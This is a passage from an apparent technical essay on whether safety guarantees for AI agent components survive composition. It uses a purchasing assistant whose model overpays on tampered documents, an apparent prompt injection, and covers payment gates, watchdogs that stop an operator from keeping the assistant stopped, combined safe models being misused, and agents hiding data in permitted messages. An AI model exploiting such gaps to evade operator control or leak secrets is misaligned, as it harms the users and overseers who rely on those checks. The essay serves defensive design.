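Conversely, if B contains a trajectory b that lacks the property, then joining the component to some partner gives a system that also contains b. The partner can be a simple script that sends the component exactly the inputs in b and accepts any output. Since b belongs to B and its inputs are the ones the script sends, it satisfies both components' descriptions and is therefore a trajectory of the joined system. For the model, we can take b = (tampered, 500) and a script that always sends a tampered document. The joined system then allows proposals of 0, 50 and 500 dollars, the last of which exceeds the limit.

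A guarantee thus holds in every possible system exactly when it holds for the component's open behaviour. It can also hold in a particular product even if the open behaviour violates it. For example, the model's open behaviour breaks the 100-dollar limit, but an assistant that uses the model and reads only from an archive of clean documents stays within the limit.

Both proofs use only Willems' definitions, and computer scientists have long relied on the same idea. Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, proved a version for systems with finitely many states. They wanted to check components separately because a system's number of states grows exponentially with the number of parallel processes. They showed that a component can simulate any composition that contains it, so a statement about all runs, if true of the component, is also true of the composition.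 To avoid checking each environment separately, they constructed a maximal environment, which can do anything at each step. A component satisfies such a statement in every environment exactly when it satisfies it in the maximal one, so one check is enough. The arbitrary user is a maximal environment for Julius's buffer.

The theorem depends on connection only removing trajectories. *Reasoning about Composition Using Property Transformers and Their Conjugates* (Charpentier and Chandy, 2000) studies composition more generally, and in one of its models composition adds things instead. Each system is a bag of coloured balls, and composing two systems means pouring their bags together. Suppose that any bag with a red ball must contain at least two colours. An empty bag meets this requirement, but if we pour it together with a bag that holds a single red ball, the result does not. Charpentier and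 Chandy calculate that every system containing a given bag meets the requirement exactly when that bag has at least one ball that is not red. In their setting, a designer may have to prove something stronger about the component than the property the system should have. For behaviours this is unnecessary, as long as the property concerns the component's own trajectories one at a time.

### What the theorem requires

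The guarantee must hold for every input the surroundings could send. For ordinary code this is sometimes easy. Liu's limit on the number of rounds in an agent's loop holds whatever the model replies, so it carries over to every assistant that contains the loop, provided each call returns. Developers can also get such a guarantee for a model by having the sampling software exclude certain replies. If the software allows only whole numbers from 0 to 100 in the amount field, no prompt can lead to a proposal of 500 dollars. Successful tests alone do not establish B ⊆ P.

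The component must also stay the same when somebody connects it. A resistor stays the same when an engineer solders it into a circuit, but software teams often alter a component to make it fit. They might rewrite the model's instructions or train it further on the office's invoices, and the provider might replace it with a new version. The altered component has its own open behaviour B′. The old guarantee still applies if B′ ⊆ B, as when the team only adds a filter that discards some replies. Further training could make new replies possible, so the team has to establish the guarantee again afterwards.

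Finally, the description must include every connection through which the surroundings can affect the component. Suppose the developers prove the 100-dollar limit for every prompt, but only when the model's memory is empty. If another program writes to that memory in the product, the model may propose 500 dollars in response to a prompt that the proof covered.

When all of this holds, the guarantee carries over unchanged, but it still covers only proposals. To extend it to spending, the developers also have to describe the scaffold and the tool, since either can make the office pay more than the model proposed.

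### How new harm can appear

Some components that pass their tests misbehave in products, even though a component cannot do anything new in a product if connection only removes trajectories. According to *Compositional model checking* (Clarke, Long and McMillan, 1989), the main difficulty with checking components separately is that local properties often fail to hold for the whole system.

The explanation is that testers never observe a component without surroundings. Something has to send the prompts, receive the replies and stand in for the tools. These surroundings are the test harness, and in Willems' terms they are another system connected to the component. Let H be the behaviour of the harness and D that of the surroundings in the product, both written in terms of the component's variables. Even perfect testing establishes only that

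B ∩ H ⊆ P,

whereas the behaviour that matters to the office is B ∩ D. Deployment disconnects the harness and connects the product. Connecting the product removes trajectories, but disconnecting the harness brings back the ones that the harness had excluded.

In the small example, the harness is the archive of clean documents, so M ∩ H contains only (clean, 0) and (clean, 50), both within the limit of 100 dollars. In the product, a reader passes on all documents, clean or tampered, so it excludes none of the model's pairs and M ∩ D = M. All five pairs remain, and one of them, (tampered, 500), exceeds the limit. That pair was already in M before deployment, but it could not appear in the tests because the archive contains only clean documents.

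*Behavioral Mereology* (Fong, Myers and Spivak, 2021) defines a part by what it can do within a given whole, and notes that a severed hand might move in ways it could not while attached to the body. By this definition, the model in the test and the model in the product are different parts, even though they have the same weights. The paper also distinguishes between what one part allows another to do and what it ensures the other does. In M, a clean document ensures a proposal of at most 100 dollars, because every pair with a clean document is within that limit. A tampered document allows such a proposal but does not ensure it.

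A guarantee proved in a harness carries over to the product, even if the two differ, as long as the harness allows everything the product's surroundings can do. Formally, if D ⊆ H, then B ∩ D ⊆ B ∩ H ⊆ P. Clarke and colleagues model a component's environment with interface processes, which are typically much simpler than the real environment. As with descriptions of components, a simple substitute that allows more than the real environment is safe for proving that something never happens, but a set of test prompts usually allows less.

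*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) provides evidence that a model's surroundings affect its safety scores in practice. It compares models called directly with the same models inside several scaffolds. One problem it describes is that safety instructions may assume a multiple-choice format, while the scaffold calls the model in a different format. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark, meaning how much a scaffold's effect differs from one benchmark to another, explains 1.5% of the variance in the results, compared with 1.9% for the interaction between model and benchmark. Both shares are small, so these results do not suggest that scaffolds overturn safety scores in general, but the scaffold's interaction with the benchmark matters nearly as much as the model's. The paper proposes publishing each benchmark score with a "number needed to harm" for the intended kind of deployment. In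 medicine, this is the number of patients treated for each additional one harmed by the treatment.

The harness accounts for harm that can be described using one component's own variables. Spera's forbidden capability needs something from each of two agents, which makes it a property of the pair, so the preservation theorem does not apply to either agent by itself.

### Compatible connections and blocking

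Intersection can also remove trajectories that no real connection could prevent, such as the log in which the model proposes 150 dollars to a payment tool that rejects that amount. Similarly, Julius's buffer has no pop event in its empty state, so no string in the joint automaton begins with a pop, although a real user could attempt one.

For the purchasing assistant, this can turn a guarantee into nonsense. Suppose another model answers tampered documents only with a proposal of 500 dollars:

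M′ = {(clean, 0), (clean, 50), (tampered, 500)}.

The developers add a gate, a component that restricts what the others can bring about, and describe it by the rule p ≤ 100. The intersection of the two is {(clean, 0), (clean, 50)}. The limit holds, but the result also implies that tampered documents never arrive. A gate between the model and the payment tool cannot ensure this, because the suppliers decide what to send. If every document in some week is tampered with, the intersection is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every P. The developers could then prove that the assistant never overpays that week, but also that it always pays exactly 50 dollars.

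In *Compatibility of Behavior Interconnections*, Julius and van der Schaft define a condition that excludes such cases. They assume that both systems exist before anyone connects them, so the connection may affect only the future. The connection is compatible if, for every trajectory w₁ of the first system and every trajectory w₂ of the second, there are a time t and a trajectory w allowed by both systems such that, at time t, the first system can switch from w₁ to w and the second can switch from w₂ to w.

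Julius's thesis gives a physical example of a connection that fails this test. A freely oscillating mass is connected to a system whose only law is that the position is always zero. The two laws are consistent, because their intersection contains one trajectory, in which the mass never moves. But a mass that is already swinging at the moment of connection cannot switch to that trajectory, so it cannot continue in any way that satisfies both laws.

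Julius and van der Schaft also define weak compatibility, which permits a preparation stage before the connection takes effect. During this stage, each system moves to a point from which it can follow a trajectory that both allow. Similarly, an office might let all pending payments finish before it switches to a new payment tool.

In his thesis, Julius remarks that compatibility is not an issue for systems that have been connected since the beginning of time. Compatibility can still be an issue for the assistant, even though its developers connect the components before it starts to run, because new documents arrive while it runs. After each arrival, the system must be able to continue from what has already happened. For example, after the model has read a tampered document and proposed 500 dollars, the gate must have a possible next step.

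In automata, this kind of failure is usually called blocking. An automaton blocks if it stops in a state that does not count as finished. Stopping in a finished state is harmless. For example, an assistant should stop once it has paid an invoice. Julius notes that compatibility and the absence of blocking are related but different, and leaves a general treatment of the two for further research. For software, it is reasonable to combine them and call a connection compatible if it never leaves a component in a situation it cannot continue from. This adapts the published definitions to programs that run in steps.

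In the one-step example, we project the surviving pairs onto the document and check whether the projection contains every document the suppliers can send. With the rule p ≤ 100, it contains only clean documents, so the gate fails the check.

A connection can also get stuck because its components start in mismatched states. Julius connects an air-conditioned room to a thermostat that switches the cooling on at 21 degrees and off at 19. If the cooling is running but the thermostat's state corresponds to "off", the thermostat can only perform the event "on" and the cooling can only perform "off". Neither event can happen, and the temperature falls towards 10 degrees. With the opposite mismatch, it rises towards 30. The purchasing assistant could get stuck in the same way if the tool fails to send a payment but the scaffold records it as sent. The scaffold then waits for a confirmation while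 the tool waits for a request.

### Separating the proposal from the payment

Grumberg and Long prevent this kind of blocking by using Moore machines as components. A Moore machine is a standard model of circuits in which the present state determines the output. It must have a next state for every combination of inputs, and two connected machines may not set the same output. A machine therefore cannot restrict the values it receives. The gate with the rule p ≤ 100 violates the first requirement, because the proposal is its input and it has no next state for a proposal of 500 dollars.

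The repair is to use two variables for what the faulty description treated as one. Let p be the amount the model proposes and e the amount the payment tool executes. The gate accepts every p and determines e:

e = p if p ≤ 100, and e = 0 if p > 100.

For the three possible amounts, the gate's behaviour is {(0, 0), (50, 50), (500, 0)}. Paying nothing is only one possible response to an excessive proposal, and the gate could ask a person instead. Connecting this gate to M′ gives three runs, written as triples (d, p, e):

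| Document | Proposed amount | Executed amount |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 0 | 0 |
| clean | 50 | 50 |
| tampered | 500 | 0 |

No payment in any run exceeds 100 dollars, and both kinds of document still occur. The model still proposes 500 dollars for a tampered document, as it would in reality, and the proposal stays in the log, where the office can find it.

The limit is now a guarantee on the gate. It holds for the gate's open behaviour, since the executed amount is at most 100 dollars whatever the gate receives. By the preservation theorem, it carries over to any assistant that contains the gate, whether the model behaves like M, like M′ or like an untested version. The guarantee limits what the office pays only if every request to the payment tool comes through the gate. If the scaffold can also call the tool directly, the description is missing a connection, and the tool can execute a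 payment of 500 dollars while the gate's guarantee remains true.

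## Which kinds of guarantee survive connection

The preservation theorem covers guarantees such as "the model never proposes more than 100 dollars", as long as they hold for the component's open behaviour. The office also wants to be able to stop the assistant at any moment and to keep suppliers' bank details secret. If it uses several payment tools, it wants a limit on their combined spending. Connecting components affects these guarantees in different ways.

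Developers can sort guarantees by their wording, starting with the variables they mention. If the variables belong to more than one component, as with the total spent by several tools, no guarantee on a single component is enough. If they all belong to one component, developers can ask whether a single complete run could disprove the guarantee. A run with a 500-dollar proposal would disprove the 100-dollar limit, so that guarantee is about every run, and it survives connection. No single run can disprove "the operator can always stop the assistant", because the operator may not have tried to in that run. This guarantee holds only if certain runs are possible, and a connection can remove them. Other guarantees compare runs with each other, and only some of these survive.

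| Kind of guarantee | Example | Test | After connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| About every run | The model never proposes more than 100 dollars | One complete run could disprove it | Survives, though an "eventually" guarantee can hold emptily if the system gets stuck |
| That something stays possible | The operator can always stop the assistant | It needs a certain run to exist | Can be lost |
| Comparing runs | The output does not reveal the secret | It depends on how several runs relate to each other | Survives if it holds for every subset of the runs |
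| About several components | All the payment tools together spend at most 100 dollars | It mentions variables of more than one component | Does not follow from any single guarantee |

### Guarantees about every run

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of trajectories. A system with behaviour B satisfies a trace property P if B ⊆ P, as in the preservation theorem. The two basic types are safety and liveness properties, and every trace property is the intersection of one of each.

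A safety property requires that something bad never happens. The bad event must show up in finite time, and nothing later can undo it. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system may not write to the network after it has read a file. Once a log contains a file read followed by a network write, the system has broken the rule for good. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request eventually gets a response. No finite log can disprove this, because the response may still come.

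*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the distinction to AI agents. An agent should never hold two conflicting commitments at once, and it should eventually respond to every high-priority request. Nobody knows the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) in advance, so the paper defines a "safety envelope", a set of acceptable states that the agent must stay within under any policy it might generate. This is close to requiring a guarantee to hold for a component's open behaviour, and it is demanding for the same reason.

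The preservation theorem applies to both safety and liveness, but a preserved liveness guarantee can be worthless. Suppose the payment tool eventually confirms every request, but a badly written scaffold never accepts a confirmation. Every trajectory the tool allows that has a request also has a confirmation, and the scaffold allows no trajectory with a confirmation. The intersection therefore contains no trajectory with a request, so "every request is eventually confirmed" is true in the model only because there are no requests, while in the office somebody still sends a request and the tool hangs.

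Clarkson and Schneider represent a run that stops as repeating its final state forever. The hung run is then a trajectory with a request and no confirmation, so the guarantee fails, as it should. The tool alone has no such trajectory, so the preservation theorem does not cover this case. A developer can therefore rely on a liveness guarantee only if the connection is compatible.

Another problem with liveness is that few components can guarantee it in every environment. The payment tool cannot confirm anything if the bank never answers. A deadline helps with part of this. "The tool confirms the request or reports a failure within 30 seconds" is a safety property, so a finite log can show that the tool has violated it, and the tool can satisfy it even when the bank does not answer.

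### Guarantees that something stays possible

"The operator can always stop the assistant" requires that, whatever has happened so far, the run has some continuation in which the assistant stops. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar requirement, that from every initial state some run terminates, though not all runs have to. No liveness property is equivalent to this requirement. The nearest substitute, requiring every run to terminate, is much stronger.

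Willems has a precise concept for this kind of possibility. A system whose laws do not change over time is controllable if it can switch from any of its trajectories to any other, perhaps after a delay. Formally, for all w₁ and w₂ in B there must be a time T ≥ 0 and a trajectory w in B with

w(t) = w₁(t) for t < 0, and w(t) = w₂(t − T) for t ≥ T.

The trajectory w matches w₁ before time 0, makes the transition between times 0 and T, and from time T onwards follows w₂ from its time 0. Willems' motivation is that w₁ may be an undesirable way of operating and w₂ a desirable one. The older definition of controllability concerned a system's internal state, and Willems objected that a system could fail it merely because somebody had chosen the state variables badly.

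Suppose that at each step the assistant is either running (1) or stopped (0). The operator can switch it at any time, so every sequence of 0s and 1s is possible. This behaviour is controllable even with T = 0, because any past can precede any future. Now we connect the assistant to a script that allows no change of mode. Only two sequences remain, all 1s and all 0s. Both modes are still possible, but a running assistant can never stop.

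A connection can also take away the operator's power to keep the assistant stopped while leaving the system controllable. Many servers have a watchdog, a program that restarts another program when it stops. If the watchdog restarts the assistant after one step, it removes every sequence with two 0s in a row. The remaining sequences still satisfy Willems' definition, because the system can put a 1 between any remaining past and any remaining future. But the sequence of all 0s is gone, so the operator can interrupt the assistant but not keep it stopped. Controllability only requires that the system can switch between the trajectories that remain, so even a system that can only run is controllable. The operator's guarantee therefore requires both that the system can stay stopped and that it can switch to staying stopped after any past.

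The definition also does not specify who or what causes the switch. Fong and colleagues restate controllability as compatibility between a past and a later future, meaning that at least one behaviour of the whole system contains both. In their terms, the past allows that future but need not ensure it. An operator wants more than this, because the assistant may stop only in runs where the language model happens to produce the outputs that stopping requires.

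It is safer to replace the possibility with a guarantee about every run: "after the operator presses stop, the assistant makes no payment until the operator restarts it". If this holds for the assistant's open behaviour, it still holds after any connection. It fails if the assistant accepts a restart command from any program, so developers who checked it would discover the watchdog problem before they installed a watchdog. They must still make sure that no other component can prevent the operator from pressing the button, which in Willems' terms must remain a free variable.

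Guarantees of usefulness can also fail when components are connected. "The assistant can pay a genuine invoice" may hold for each component but not for the whole product. Similarly, a reviewer that can catch errors may be unable to catch those made by a writer with the same base model.

### Guarantees that compare runs

Suppose a tool's developers guarantee that its mean response time over all runs is at most one second. In nine of its ten possible runs it takes 0.5 seconds, and in the tenth it takes 5 seconds, so the mean is 0.95 seconds. If a product that uses the tool causes only the slow run, the mean is 5 seconds. The guarantee then fails, even though the tool is unchanged, because the connection has removed the runs that kept the mean low. A guarantee on a model's average benchmark score can fail in the same way if the product sends the model mostly hard prompts.

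For some guarantees, whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs exist. Clarkson and Schneider call such a guarantee a hyperproperty. It is a set H of behaviours, and a system with behaviour B satisfies it if B ∈ H. Possibility guarantees are hyperproperties too. A guarantee P about every run corresponds to the hyperproperty consisting of all subsets of P.

According to *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a hyperproperty H is subset-closed if every smaller behaviour satisfies it whenever a larger one does:

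if B₁ ⊆ B₂ and B₂ ∈ H, then B₁ ∈ H.

Subset-closed guarantees survive connection because a component's behaviour in the connected system is always a subset of its open behaviour. If a guarantee is not subset-closed, some behaviour satisfies it but has a subset that does not, and a partner that restricts the component to that subset breaks the guarantee. In software, a partner usually restricts only the values it sends, so it cannot produce every subset. A guarantee that is not subset-closed may therefore still hold in a particular product, but showing this requires a separate argument.

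One way to test for this is to write the guarantee out in terms of runs. If it uses only "for every run", it is subset-closed. If it also needs "there is a run", the connection may remove that run. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) makes the same distinction for the automatic checking of hyperproperties. A program can check a guarantee that uses only "for every run" by placing copies of the system side by side and looking for a forbidden combination. This method is not enough for a guarantee that alternates between "for every" and "there is".

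Observability survives connection. In Willems' theory, a variable w₁ is observable from w₂ if anyone who knows the system's laws and sees w₂ can work out w₁. Formally, if (a, w₂) and (b, w₂) are both trajectories in B, then a = b. If an auditor can work out every payment from the assistant's log, this remains true after any connection, because connection only removes runs, and removing runs cannot create two runs with the same log and different payments.

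Secrecy often requires that somebody who sees one variable cannot work out another. Suppose a component hides a secret bit h with a key bit k and outputs o = h xor k, which is 0 if h and k are equal and 1 if they differ. The component has four possible runs, one for each combination of h and k.

| Secret h | Key k | Output o | If a partner fixes k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | remains |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | removed |
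| 1 | 0 | 1 | remains |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | removed |

While k is free, each output o occurs with both values of h, so someone who sees only o cannot tell the value of h. Now suppose we connect the component to a partner that always sends k = 0, perhaps because a developer fixed the key for a repeatable test and forgot to change it back. Only two runs remain, and o equals h in both. The output now reveals the secret, although the component is unchanged and both runs were possible before the connection.

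The guarantee was that for every possible secret h and every possible output o, some run contains both. The connection removed the only run with h = 0 and o = 1, so the guarantee no longer holds. It also made h observable from o.

This definition of secrecy concerns only what is possible. A key that is 0 in 99% of runs satisfies it, even though the output equals the secret in those runs. A developer who wants real secrecy has to make assumptions about how the partner chooses the key, including how often it chooses each value.

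Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example. A system's specification allows it to output 0, 1 or a secret bit h, so the set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. A programmer then implements the system so that it always outputs h. The specification allows every run of this implementation, but the implementation leaks the secret. The programmer has removed some of the allowed runs, whereas in the xor example a connected component removes them.

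Some secrecy properties are subset-closed. Clarkson and Schneider's example is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that start the same for a user without clearance also look the same to that user afterwards. This requirement uses only "for every run", so it survives connection. A component can meet it by never using the secret to compute its public output. The xor component fails it even by itself, because its output varies with the key. A language model that samples its replies at random will usually fail it too, because its replies vary even when no secret is involved. The kind of secrecy that survives best is therefore hard to get from a language model, and developers may have to get it from the code around the model instead.

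### Two secure machines that leak together

Computer security researchers studied this problem decades before AI agents. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) raised it for systems that handle both secret and public messages. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives a counterexample with two machines, A and B.

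Machine A sends and receives secret messages. At some point it sends the public message "stop", and then it announces whether the number of secret messages so far was odd or even. A public observer learns nothing from this about the secret messages A received, because A can also send secret messages of its own at any time. An extra secret output cancels the effect of an extra secret input on the announcement, so either announcement is possible whatever secret messages came in. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

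Now we connect the machines so that each receives the other's secret outputs, and B receives A's "stop". Both machines count every secret message that passes between them. If three such messages pass and nothing comes in from outside, both announce "odd". If A also receives one secret message from outside, A announces "even" and B announces "odd". An observer who sees two different announcements knows that at least one secret message came from outside.

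The observer learns this only by comparing the two announcements, since A's announcement alone still reveals nothing. Each machine's guarantee still holds, but the pair now leaks secret information.

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes a stronger property called restrictiveness, which does carry over to connected systems. Call two states of a machine equivalent if they differ only in secret information, and two sequences of messages equivalent if they contain the same public messages in the same order. A machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

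- It accepts every input in every state.
- Equivalent inputs take equivalent states to equivalent states.
- If the machine can produce some outputs from one state, it can produce equivalent outputs from any equivalent state, and the resulting states are again equivalent.

Machine B is not restrictive, because a secret input immediately before "stop" changes what "stop" leads to.

Two restrictive machines, A and B, form a restrictive machine when joined, and the proof considers each kind of message in turn. A state of the joined machine is a pair of states, one from each machine, and two pairs are equivalent if their A states are equivalent and so are their B states. By the second condition, equivalent states stay equivalent when a machine receives equivalent inputs from outside. By the third condition, if A can produce an output from one state, it can produce an equivalent output from any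 equivalent state. If that output goes to B, then B receives equivalent inputs, so its states stay equivalent by the second condition. The same argument works for B's outputs.

Restrictiveness contains a "there is" because it requires a matching output to exist. It still survives connection because the first condition requires the partner to accept every input, so the partner cannot block the matching output or remove the run that contains it. McCullough's theorem therefore allows this kind of guarantee by restricting the partner.

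Whether a guarantee survives connection can also depend on whether messages flow back. Noninterference is the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what public users see. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference carries over to the whole system when components are connected without feedback, and gave a method for composing systems with feedback. The no-feedback theorem rarely applies to AI agents, because the results of their tool calls nearly always return to the model.

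### Guarantees about several components

Suppose the office has three payment tools, each with a guarantee that it never pays more than 100 dollars in a run. If each pays 50 dollars, all three respect the limit and the office has spent 150. With e₁, e₂ and e₃ as the amounts, the office wants

e₁ + e₂ + e₃ ≤ 100,

while the three guarantees together establish only that the total is at most 300. The developers could choose stronger guarantees that do imply the total, for instance by dividing the limit into budgets.

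If one tool made all three payments, the total would be a variable of that tool, and a limit on it would be a guarantee about every run. So the same requirement can be a different kind of guarantee if a developer tears the system into different parts. In another example, from Clarkson and Schneider, a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all k of them, even across different runs. This guarantee is subset-closed, so it still holds for any one component after connection. But if the secret has two shares and each of two components outputs a different one, anyone can reconstruct the secret even though both components keep their guarantees.

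The problem also occurs in hardware. Modern processors guess what a program will do next and start work early, and a wrong guess can leave traces that reveal secrets. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) describes leaks that need two kinds of guessing at once, so an analysis of either kind alone cannot find them. The paper proves that a program that is secure with the mechanisms combined is also secure with each one separately. The converse is false, so testing one mechanism at a time does not establish that a program is secure when the mechanisms are combined.

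Spera's theorem makes this kind of failure precise for AI agents. A system has a set of capabilities and some rules, each of which adds a new capability when all of its prerequisites are present. The closure cl(A) of a set A is everything one can obtain by starting with A and applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The proof uses three capabilities, u, v and f, and one rule, that u and v together give f. If f is forbidden, then

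cl({u}) = {u}, cl({v}) = {v}, and cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}.

An agent with only u is safe, and so is an agent with only v, but the two together are not. In the office, u could be reading suppliers' bank details, v sending messages to outsiders, and f leaking those details.

No smaller example exists. Each agent must have a capability that the other lacks, and f must differ from both, since otherwise one of the agents would already be unsafe. The rule must also have at least two prerequisites. If every rule has only one, anything the pair can obtain traces back to a single capability of one agent, which could have obtained it alone, so safety composes. But rules with several prerequisites seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use trajectories from two public benchmarks (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The benchmarks contain ordinary tasks, so the figure measures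 how often tools depend on each other jointly, not how often combining them is dangerous.

The theorem does not show that most pairs of safe agents are unsafe, or that no guarantee on a component carries over. It assumes that the agents pool all their capabilities and keep them permanently, so it cannot represent a connection that passes on only some of them. It also counts an agent with only u as safe on the assumption that nobody gives that agent v. In Willems' terms, this checks safety in one test harness, and the agent's open behaviour may include reaching f with outside help. The theorem is therefore consistent with the preservation theorem, and both are true.

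Spera also gives a criterion for when a group of agents is safe: the closure of their combined set of capabilities must contain nothing forbidden. Checking this takes little computing time if the rules are known. That condition is hard to meet for language models, because nobody has a complete list of what a model can do with a given combination of tools.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people could misuse several real models together even when each was safe by itself, and argued that developers should test combinations too. This can happen without the guarantee on any individual model failing, because a model that never produces a malicious output can still produce harmless outputs that contribute to harm elsewhere. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found a related weakness in all seven agents it tested, so newer safety training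 has not removed the problem.

*Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for studying groups of agents over long periods, also criticises certifying models in isolation. A model that passes may behave unsafely among models from other vendors, so the paper recommends testing in representative mixtures. In the paper's explanation, the model itself misbehaves because other agents prompt or persuade it in ways that the evaluation did not include. A better guarantee on the model could in principle prevent this, but not the misuse that Jones and colleagues describe.

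### Splitting capabilities among bounded agents

If harm needs several capabilities at once, one could also conclude that keeping them apart is safer. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) proposes building systems from agents with limited information, computing power, authority and tools. Its main example is an assistant that reads private data, processes text from strangers and sends messages externally. If one agent has all three abilities, a stranger's text can induce it to send out private data. Splitting the abilities so that no agent has all three means the data has to cross an interface between agents on its way out, where developers can log, filter or block what crosses.

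This starts from the same kind of rule as Spera's conclusion, although the two sound like opposites. Spera shows what happens when agents with different prerequisites pool them, and Hyland and colleagues want to prevent that pooling. Spera's framework supports them on one point. Every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, so taking a capability away from a safe agent never makes it unsafe.

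*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review of agents in areas such as power systems, also favours separate roles. Developers in these areas often use different agents for planning, execution and validation, which the review argues keeps a component's failure local and makes it easier to inspect. This is plausible, but it does not address harm that arises when every component works as intended.

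Hyland and colleagues state that the guarantees on the components, P₁ to Pₙ, do not in general imply G, the guarantee the system needs. Without theorems about when they do, modularity is, in their words, "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee". Agents can recombine their capabilities by delegating tasks to each other, and an agent may hide forbidden information in a message it has permission to send. The proposal therefore depends on the connections not letting the agents reassemble what the designers separated.

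Suppose the agent that reads the bank details can send any text to the agent that writes to outsiders. Then the two can leak the details as easily as a single agent could, so splitting the work adds almost no protection. The designers need to limit what passes between the agents. They might want a guarantee that the messages reveal nothing about the bank details, but that guarantee is a comparison between runs and may not survive connection.

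A guarantee that every message is a whole number from 0 to 100 is weaker but survives connection, because it applies to every run. It also limits the leak, since each message has 101 possible values and so carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits. A ten-digit account number with random digits contains about 33.2 bits, so the agent needs at least five messages to send it all, unless it can also signal through their timing. If the interface permits only one message per invoice, one invoice cannot leak a whole account number this way, but five invoices could.

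## Stating what each component assumes about the others

The purchasing assistant's language model can break the 100-dollar limit when it reads a tampered document, so the preservation theorem does not apply to that limit. The developers can still establish a weaker statement, called a contract, that the model never proposes more than 100 dollars when the text is clean. Another component then has to keep tampered text away from the model, and the developers can check whether any does.

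### Contracts as sets of trajectories

A contract for a component is a pair (A, G) of sets of trajectories over the component's variables. The assumption A restricts what the surroundings may send, and the guarantee G contains the trajectories that the developers consider acceptable. A component with open behaviour B meets the contract if

B ∩ A ⊆ G.

For the model, A contains every pair (v, p) in which the text v is clean, and G contains every pair in which the proposal p is at most 100. The intersection M ∩ A is {(clean, 0), (clean, 50)}, which lies inside G, so the model meets this contract. The formula is the same as for the test harness, with A in place of H. Unlike a harness, which testers often leave undescribed, A is part of the contract, so anyone who wants to use the component can read it.

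Equivalently, every trajectory in B is either outside A or in G. This holds for every run of the open behaviour, so it still holds after any connection. If the office connects the model to a careless reader, the contract is still true, but its assumption is now false, so it no longer limits the proposal.

Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink (2021), in *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems*, develop contracts within Willems' theory. They call an environment compatible with a contract if the assumption A allows every input the environment can produce, and a component must satisfy the guarantee G in every compatible environment. They prove that it is enough to check the component in one environment, A itself. A compatible environment produces only inputs that belong to A, so every trajectory of the component in that environment is also a trajectory of the component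 connected to A. A is also a compatible environment, so a component that violates G when connected to A does not meet the contract. A is therefore Grumberg and Long's maximal environment, restricted to what the assumption allows.

Some contracts are impossible for any component to meet. A component cannot restrict its own inputs, so any restriction that the guarantee G places on them must already follow from the assumption A. For example, the model cannot meet a contract that assumes nothing and guarantees that the text it reads is clean, because it has to read whatever arrives. Even a contract that satisfies this condition may be impossible to meet. In an example from Shali and colleagues, the output must equal the rate of change of the input, whatever the input is, and no system of the kind they study can do this. If the contract instead assumes that the input is constant, a system that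 always outputs 0 meets it. A strong assumption can make a contract easy to meet, and if A is empty, so that no input satisfies it, every component meets the contract.

### What linear systems have and language models lack

The components in this work obey linear differential equations with constant coefficients, which turns the inclusion B ∩ A ⊆ G into a question of algebra. Let R₁(s) and R₂(s) be matrices of polynomials in which s stands for differentiation, and let B₁ and B₂ contain the solutions w of

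R₁(d/dt)w = 0 and R₂(d/dt)w = 0.

Let B₁ and B₂ be the sets of trajectories w that satisfy R₁(d/dt)w = 0 and R₂(d/dt)w = 0. Then B₁ ⊆ B₂ exactly when R₂(s) = K(s)R₁(s) for some polynomial matrix K(s), so a computer can check the inclusion by looking for K instead of examining infinitely many trajectories. For example, R₁ = s describes the functions whose derivative is zero, which are the constants, and R₂ = s² describes those whose second derivative is zero, which are the straight lines. Here K(s) = s works, so every constant is a straight line. The reverse inclusion fails because it would need s = K(s)s², and K(s) = 1/s is not a polynomial.

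The definition of a contract still applies to language models, but there is no such test for them because developers have only samples of M.

Another advantage of linear contracts is that their assumptions and guarantees are equations in the same variables, whereas developers can interpret a word like "clean" differently. Suppose the reader's developers take it to mean "without hidden characters", and the model's developers tested the model on text without instructions to the assistant. An invoice that openly asks the assistant to pay 500 dollars is then clean for the reader but not for the model, so the two contracts don't fit together even though they use the same word.

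### Replacing a component

Providers replace language models often, so the office needs to know when a new model can take the place of an old one. Contract theory answers this with refinement. A contract C₁ = (A₁, G₁) refines C₂ = (A₂, G₂) if every environment compatible with C₂ is compatible with C₁, and every component that meets C₁ also meets C₂. As long as some component can meet C₁, Shali and colleagues show that this is equivalent to two inclusions:

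A₂ ⊆ A₁ and A₂ ∩ G₁ ⊆ G₂.

The inclusions mean that C₁ assumes no more than C₂ and guarantees at least as much wherever C₂'s assumption holds. They are sufficient for any component B that meets C₁ to meet C₂. Since A₂ ⊆ A₁, every trajectory in B ∩ A₂ is also in B ∩ A₁, and so in G₁. The trajectory is therefore in A₂ ∩ G₁, which is contained in G₂.

Suppose the office's contract assumes clean text in English and guarantees proposals of at most 100 dollars. A new model whose contract covers clean text in any language, with a limit of 80 dollars, can replace the old model without any change to the other components. A model with a limit of 50 dollars that assumes one-page invoices is not a valid replacement, because its stricter guarantee does not cover a two-page invoice. The provider also has to show that the new model meets its contract.

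### Checking a chain

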